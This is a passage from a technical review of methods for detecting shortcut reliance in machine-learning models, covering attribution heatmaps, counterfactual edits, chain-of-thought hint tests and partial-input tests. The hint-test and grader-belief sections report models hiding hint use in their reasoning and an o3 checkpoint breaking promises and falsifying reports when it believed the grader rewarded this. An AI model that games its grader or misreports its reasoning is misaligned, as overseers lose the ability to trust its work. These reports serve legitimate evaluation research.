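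Whether the scores describe the model or the data depends on whether the draws are independent or conditional. Independent draws break the correlation between features, so a feature gets credit only if the model uses it. Conditional draws keep the correlation, so a feature also gets credit for what it reveals about the others. Both methods give the same scores when the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws are right in principle, because the aim is to learn what the model would do if someone set its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one of their examples, a bank's customers want to know what to change to get a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set them to their average values one at a time,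 starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the ranking from independent draws than when they followed the one from conditional draws.

In their other example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to select a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had not selected. This helps a biologist decide which genes to study, but it doesn't show which genes the model uses.

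Independent draws are thus better for testing reliance, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they produce inputs unlike the training data, while conditional draws require a further model of how the features are related. A network may behave erratically on unnatural inputs, and the scores will include that behaviour.

### Grouping heatmaps to find strategies

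A heatmap explains one prediction, so someone who looks at only a few may miss a cue that appears in only some of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to search a whole dataset. SpRAy grouped the horse heatmaps and revealed the padding on the aeroplane pictures.

SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every picture in a category and shrinks them all to the same size. It then measures how similar the heatmaps are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, give a common formula for the similarity of two heatmaps h₁ and h₂:

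s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. A clustering algorithm treats the similarities as links in a network and looks for groups that are strongly linked inside and weakly linked to each other. To find them, it computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. If there are, say, four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A large jump like this, called an eigengap, suggests that the model uses distinct strategies. A person then looks at the groups and decides which strategies make sense.

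For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups. Two of them highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones, so one cue can produce more than one group. This probably happened because SpRAy compares where the highlighted pixels are, and the tag's position differed between the two picture shapes.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that SpRAy also works with other attribution methods. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets, using the eigengap to rank categories so that people can inspect the most suspicious ones first.

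However, SpRAy finds differences between strategies rather than faults. If a model used the same spurious cue in every picture, the heatmaps might form a single group and nothing would stand out. Cues that cover the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit, are hard to separate in a heatmap. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering scores from the network's deeper layers instead, where such features are often more distinct. In an example with handwritten zeros, half of them red, SpRAy produced two clear groups: zeros the model recognised by colour and zeros it recognised by shape.

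The same study also tested SpRAy under harder conditions. The researchers used it to identify which pictures contained the cue, because many methods for correcting a model need that information. In some of the datasets, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures, so each of the two kinds of exception made up only 1%. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance. Strong shortcuts often come with severe imbalance, because exceptions to the cue are rare in the training data.

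SpRAy is still used on medical models. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to brain scans. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) group current methods for finding shortcuts into two families. One, which includes SpRAy, looks for unusual explanations, and the other looks for unusual concepts inside the network. In their framework, experts still inspect what the software finds.

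### Heatmaps that survive scrambled weights

All of this assumes that a heatmap reflects what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the heatmap changed. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them. It got more than 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

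Input gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, a method that computes gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. It also computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps did not change however many layers the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained network. A heatmap that neatly outlines a lung may therefore contain no information about whether the model uses the lung.

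The integrated gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, so pixels that had counted for the bird could now count against it. When the researchers included the signs in the ranking, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

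In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend some of the methods that did badly on randomization checks. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, which also scores poorly on such checks. They accept that a good heatmap should depend on the network's weights, but argue that the check is a poor way to rank methods.

Their first reason is that the test favors noisy methods. SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original study, compares the structure of two images. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated random patterns score close to the lowest possible similarity, so a method that produced pure noise would appear very sensitive to the scrambling. Gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they passed.

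Scrambling a network's top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged, so an accurate heatmap may look similar before and after. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and the heatmap should ignore the lake in both cases. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, which let information bypass a scrambled layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the outputs after scrambling a single layer still correlated with the original outputs, so the heatmaps should have stayed similar too.

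In a different test, they replaced parts of each picture with a blurred copy and compared the change in output with the scores. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. When a picture has only one object, an outline of it looks plausible for almost any network.

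These replies are good reasons not to discard a method because it failed one check, but they don't fully explain the original result. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer, so the argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply there. Their warning about judging heatmaps by eye also still holds.

Researchers now use the check more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it without SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

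### What a score can't reveal

A score can depend on the trained weights and still fail to show what the model would do if a feature changed. Take a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Now compare three models:

- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1, so increasing the feature increases the output.
- The second rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, so small changes near the input have no effect.
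- The third rises to 2 by the halfway point and then falls back to 1, so increasing the feature reduces the output.

All three get a score of 1, yet they behave in opposite ways near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for methods that are both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

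In the theorem, a user sees the scores for one input and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves as one feature varies within a certain range. For example, the output may change with the pixels of a watermark, or it may not. Call the second possibility "no reliance" and the first "reliance". Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly concludes "reliance", and specificity is the probability that they correctly conclude "no reliance", each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

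specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than a coin flip.

The result holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in any given way within that range and switch to a different piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this second condition. As in the example with three models, the proof keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere until the score takes whatever value is needed.

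The theorem is narrower than *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) suggests, and it leaves several questions open. The paper describes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that the scores are misleading for any particular trained network. Someone who knows more about the model can do better, and if the model is linear, the scores describe its behaviour exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't directly cover a feature that is simply present or absent, such as a hospital tag. The researchers say the proof would extend to discrete features, but only those with more than a few possible values.

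Experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. Ten networks were trained on each dataset, and attribution methods were used to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The true answers came from varying the feature and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, so they provide less evidence about a cue that covers a whole region, such as a tag. Whether attribution finds cues that experimenters have planted has to be tested separately.

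Recent papers state these limits more explicitly. Sarpong and Commey reviewed 105 works and concluded that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They recommend that researchers report how they defined a missing feature, which baseline and path they used, which altered inputs they counted as close to the original, and how they passed relevance back through the network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on how stable rankings of correlated features can be.

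Newer methods can still outperform older ones on specific tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores by training, and it scores the internal components of language models instead of their inputs. It did better than integrated gradients and a version of LRP in all ten of its comparisons on tasks such as grammar and arithmetic.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate how many runs are needed to detect whether a 5% change in the pixels can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of such cases with no false alarms.

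## Editing one feature and watching the prediction

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue and run the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by pasting the horse tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and DeGrave and colleagues did it by swapping the markers on two X-rays. A *counterfactual edit* changes one feature of an input while keeping the correct answer and, as far as possible, everything else the same.

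A single edited picture shows that a cue can change a prediction, but measuring how much it usually does takes many pairs. Let x be an original input, x′ its edited copy, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y, the label that goes with the cue. The shift for one pair is the edited value minus the original:

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

If removing the hospital tag lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15. Researchers average the shifts over n pairs and apply a paired t-test, which compares the average with the scatter of the individual shifts:

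t = mean(Δp) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the shifts. Comparing each X-ray with its own edited copy removes the differences between patients, which are often much larger than the effect of a tag. With enough pairs, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, so studies also set a minimum shift or report an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d, which is mean(Δp) / s and doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

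Some studies measure the shift in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because even a large change in the odds barely changes a probability near 0 or 1. In the marker experiment, the COVID-19 probability for the positive image fell from above 99.9% to about 99%. The probability dropped by about one percentage point, but the odds fell at least tenfold, from more than 999:1 to about 99:1.

### From a correlation to confirmed reliance

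Someone has to think of a cue before it can be tested this way. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process for text classifiers, from proposing cues to testing them. Their main test case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI.

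UNMASK begins by giving a language model, GPT-4o, batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns and writes each as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "don't". A second language model checks that each rule's code matches its description, and the software merges near-duplicates. On MNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposals to 172 rules.

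UNMASK next looks for correlations between the rules and the labels. It counts how often each rule and label occur together and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the two were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no rule were related to any label. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the rules that pass. UNMASK retests the surviving rules on the 30% of examples it set aside, then scores those that pass again and keeps the top ten.

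The negation rule has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. When the rule is true, 53% of pairs are contradictions, so the odds are 0.53 / 0.47, or about 1.13. Dividing by 2.86 gives odds of about 0.39 when the rule is false, so 28% of those pairs are contradictions. The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but its tables show that the figure applies to the whole list of words.

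UNMASK uses BERT and RoBERTa only after these steps. It first screens the ten rules by testing the models on counter-examples, such as pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. It keeps the rule if a model answers "contradiction" more often on these than on pairs without the cue. All ten rules passed for both models, but this is weak evidence, because sentences with negation may be harder for other reasons.

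The final test is the counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code checks that the rule is now false, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK confirms a rule if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. Five of the ten rules illustrate the range of results:

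| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
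| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

In total, UNMASK confirmed nine rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs of each. Both models learned from the same data, so a correlation in the data does not show that a given model uses it. For example, removing the pattern in the table's fourth rule had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

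Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last rule, which has the highest odds ratio and failed for both models, but that evidence is weaker. The average shift for BERT was about as large as for the negation rule, and Cohen's d was slightly larger (0.32 compared with 0.28). The rule failed because only 27 pairs were available, which gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect that size, so BERT may well rely on this pattern too.

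On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found rules linking words such as "excellent" and "terrible" to the verdict. The correlations were strong, with average odds ratios of about 5. It had enough examples to test 13 of these rules on BERT and confirmed none, with average shifts in the prediction below one percentage point. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive has to express the praise in other words, so the result shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words. The experiment used a single training run.

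UNMASK then uses the confirmed rules to repair the models, for example by retraining only the last layer. It can't find a cue that is hard to express as a line of code, such as a writer's style.

### Editing images with a generator

Raising someone's eyebrows in a photograph without changing the rest of the face is harder than cutting out a tag. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) make such edits with DETECT, a system that uses the image generator StyleGAN. StyleGAN is a network that produces realistic pictures from a long list of numbers. Many of these numbers, called channels, each control one visible property, such as the shape of the eyebrows or the lighting.

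DETECT generates a picture and uses gradients to choose the channels most likely to affect the classifier. It changes one channel at a time by a fixed amount, generates the new picture and runs the classifier on it. A channel counts as influential if the classifier's raw score for its answer drops by at least 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the two versions and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, a change to the glasses is relevant and a change to the eyebrows is not.

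The researchers tested two such classifiers: a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on the task, which was 99.7% accurate, and a vision transformer with only its last part trained on the task, which was 99.2% accurate. About 65% of the influential channels were relevant for the ResNet, but only 41% for the transformer. The ResNet's irrelevant channels included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer's included face width and lighting. SpRAy, the method that groups heatmaps, didn't separate these cues. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the area around the glasses, which could reflect either the glasses or something next to them.

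These percentages count channels, so they don't measure how often a cue would cause a mistake on real photographs. A channel that changes the answer in two generated pictures counts as much as one that changes it in fifty. The comparison does show that two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can depend on different properties of a face.

### Changing the fact that should matter

A model that gives the same answer to every input would pass any test in which the answer should stay the same. To find out whether a model uses the stable feature, researchers also have to change that feature and check whether the answer changes with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on language models in *The Model Says Walk* (2026).

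They started with a question that had spread on social media: someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, however short the distance. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for seven models with public weights. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. A model whose decision depended on the need to bring the car would have a negative score at every distance, whatever it recommended for coffee.

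In all seven models, the car wash curve instead had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. It got the question right because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away.

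For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit reversed the right answer. In one pair, they replaced a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Let p₁ be the probability that a model takes the more demanding option when the constraint applies, and p₂ the probability that it does so when the constraint is gone. The measure is

S = p₁ − p₂

A model that ignores the constraint gets an S score of 0, and a perfect model gets 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 because it took the demanding option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. It ranked first of ten models by accuracy on the scenarios with a constraint, but fourth by S. All ten models took the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they failed to take it when it was necessary, so testing only the scenarios with a constraint overstated every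 model's performance.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

A shift in the prediction is evidence of reliance on the cue only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the prediction. Rewriting a sentence may also change its meaning, or make it so awkward that the model responds to the awkwardness. Several checks can reveal these side effects, but none fully solves the problem.

A person can read the edits to check whether they keep the correct label. For *UNMASK*, one reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The failures could still matter because several of the effects in the table are only about 10 points or smaller. If one edit in ten changed the right answer, as in the MNLI sample, and the model correctly dropped the old label from near certainty to near zero on those edits, this alone would lower the average probability by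 about 10 points. The real contribution is probably smaller, because all five MNLI failures were borderline, such as a "never" that became "rarely".

An edit may also remove several cues at once. When a sentence matched more than one confirmed pattern, UNMASK removed them together by default, so the shift in prediction for each rule is an upper limit on that rule's own effect. With patterns removed together, all ten rules passed for both models on a dataset of toxic online comments. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, the rule for interjections no longer passed for BERT.

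Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" caused the largest shift on that dataset, about 67 points. These words are probably not a spurious cue, since an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic. The edit shows that the model relies on them, but whether it should depends on the task.

Li and colleagues used stricter checks. Five people rated each version of a scenario without seeing its counterpart, and at least four had to agree on the right answer. Two others compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The versions could differ in length by at most two words. Only four of 100 looser rewrites from an earlier part of the study met the researchers' criteria for a minimal edit.

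They also made control edits that added an irrelevant clause. To test whether stating the constraint helped, they added that the couch was "far too heavy to carry". For the control, they instead described its light gray fabric cover, in a clause of similar length in the same place. Subtracting the control's effect from the first edit's effect removes the effect of making the text longer. DeGrave and colleagues used the same idea when they swapped random patches of X-rays to compare with the effect of swapping the markers.

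Generated images are harder to check because StyleGAN's channels don't separate visible properties perfectly. An edit to the eyebrows, for example, may also change the shading on the glasses. When an edit clearly changed the glasses and slightly changed something else, DETECT counted it as relevant. The vision-language model agreed less with human annotators about relevance than about how to label the pictures.

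The cleanest edits insert a fixed piece of text. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had models grade solutions to maths problems. They added one of three sentences, in which the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect or was unsure, and kept everything else identical. The average shift in log-odds between two of the sentences therefore measures how strongly the user's opinion affects the grade. On test data that reversed the association between opinion and correctness, six models without extra training had an average AUC of 0.11, far worse than chance. Averaging each model's predictions over the three sentences raised the average AUC to 0.61.

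For a second task, the same researchers had Claude Opus rewrite biographies to change the person's gender. They point out that such edits can be longer or less fluent in one direction than in the other. One of their checks computes the probability a language model assigns to each version. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to, say, the male versions, the versions may differ in more than gender. The check can't detect errors that vary from text to text.

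Free-text answers are also difficult to compare, because two answers can give the same advice in different words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They therefore compared the answers' scores from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. But the reward model rated the same answer differently depending on the person in the prompt, so one of their methods rewrites the answers to refer to the same person and scores them all under the same prompt.

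### Hints and stated reasons

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look for cues by reading that reasoning. They use hint tests to check whether this works. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

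*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test. It uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer, so a switch is unlikely to be an independent correction. The questions are open-ended because a model can land on a hinted multiple-choice option by luck. With four options, a model that abandoned its first answer at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time. The score is

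acknowledgement rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without a hint. When a hint suggests a different answer, the model switches to that answer on 40 of them and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The 40% switch rate measures how much the model relies on the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 25%, which measures how often someone reading the model's reasoning would have learned that it used the hint.

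*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and similar cues influenced models whose written reasoning never mentioned the cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared ordinary models with ones trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint and reported lower rates, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

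Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. The rates also depended on the type of hint, and models acknowledged a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so reading only the final answer misses most of them.

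The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's explanation doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. But if the hint caused the model to switch its answer, the model relied on the hint, whether or not its reasoning was faithful in some broader sense. The edit is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the explanation is, and an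 explanation that doesn't mention a cue is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can also rely on a cue that isn't in its input. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, such a model behaves just like one that tries to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished between these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

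The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as a fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't imitate an example. The researchers avoided stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

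Changing one belief was not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways to write a loop in Python, and starts using it. It may want a high score, or it may have inferred that users prefer that style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed in the second copy, and computed

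grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

where f is a behaviour such as a coding style. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the job finished.

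| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. On coding style, the average gap also grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little otherwise. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents.

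The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests the method on three models that the researchers had each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved the gap towards users. That is plausible, but it also means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence that a model was trained to please its grader.

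The documents also had effects beyond changing the intended belief. Both versions made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Subtracting one rate from the other removes this side effect only if it was equally strong in both copies. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap there could mean that the models never considered the belief.

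## Withholding the evidence the task requires

In a *partial-input test*, researchers withhold the evidence that a task is supposed to require, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray, and measure how well a model still does. If it does much better than chance, something in the remaining input helps to predict the answers, even if nobody knows what. Researchers can run this test without first suspecting a particular cue, which they would have to do to edit one.

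Researchers can train a new model on inputs with the required evidence removed, which measures how well the answers can be predicted from what remains. Or they can remove the evidence from the input of an existing model, which measures how well that model performs without it. Neither method directly shows what a model does when it has the full input.

### Hypotheses without premises

The test became well known in language inference, the task of judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The hypothesis alone shouldn't settle this, since the same sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always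 giving the most common label. On MNLI, another dataset for this task, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the data. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same tricks. To contradict a premise, they often negated it, the cue that Ravuru and Srivastava later confirmed in BERT and RoBERTa. For a hypothesis that might or might not be true, they added a purpose, such as saying that a woman sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family. For one that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

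Other datasets had the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), by Adam Poliak and colleagues, tested ten of them, and in six, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar patterns in their writing.

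To test whether full models depended on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into an easy set, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard set, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy set and 72.7% on its hard set. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits that conclusion, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But the model probably used the premise as well, because it scored more than twice the chance rate on examples where the hypothesis had misled the hypothesis-only classifier.

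A low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee that a model given the premise will use it. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples over three rounds to fool existing models. A RoBERTa model trained on this data scored 43.3% on the second round and 43.0% on the third. A version given only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The hypotheses alone predicted the labels less well than in SNLI, but adding the premise raised the scores by only 0.7 and 1.5 points.

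### Medical questions without images

Many recent partial-input tests examine how vision-language models answer medical questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA. The other five models lost between 8 and 30 percentage points on NEJM and between 1 and 10 on JAMA.

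These results don't show that the models used shortcuts, because a patient's age, symptoms and history are legitimate evidence that a doctor would also use. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text. A high text-only score on JAMA therefore means that the benchmark is a poor test of reading images.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. With five options, guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 34% and 38% without them. The text often asked little more than what the diagnosis was, so a patient's history can't explain much of the above-chance performance. The models may have favoured common diagnoses, found clues in the options or memorised the questions,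 many of which are online. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the best response to a missing image.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks, leaving out the images or videos without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, and they often described the missing image in detail. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images they had not attached, its answers included melanoma and heart attacks. A failed upload could therefore produce a confident diagnosis instead of an error message.

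Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images, but a stricter comparison may reveal one. *OpenMedReason* (2026) scored written reasoning against checklists and found that replacing images with blanks lowered five models' reasoning scores by 30–51%, compared with roughly 25% for accuracy.

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists did on average. This is strong evidence that many answers can be predicted from the benchmark's wording, but not that the other models make no use of X-rays. It also doesn't show that the small model encodes more medical knowledge than a radiologist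 has, since it was trained on questions from the same benchmark.

### Correcting for chance

The 70–80% figure is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. This ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing, a better measure is the share of the gain over chance that remains:

share kept = (accuracy without the evidence − c) / (accuracy with it − c)

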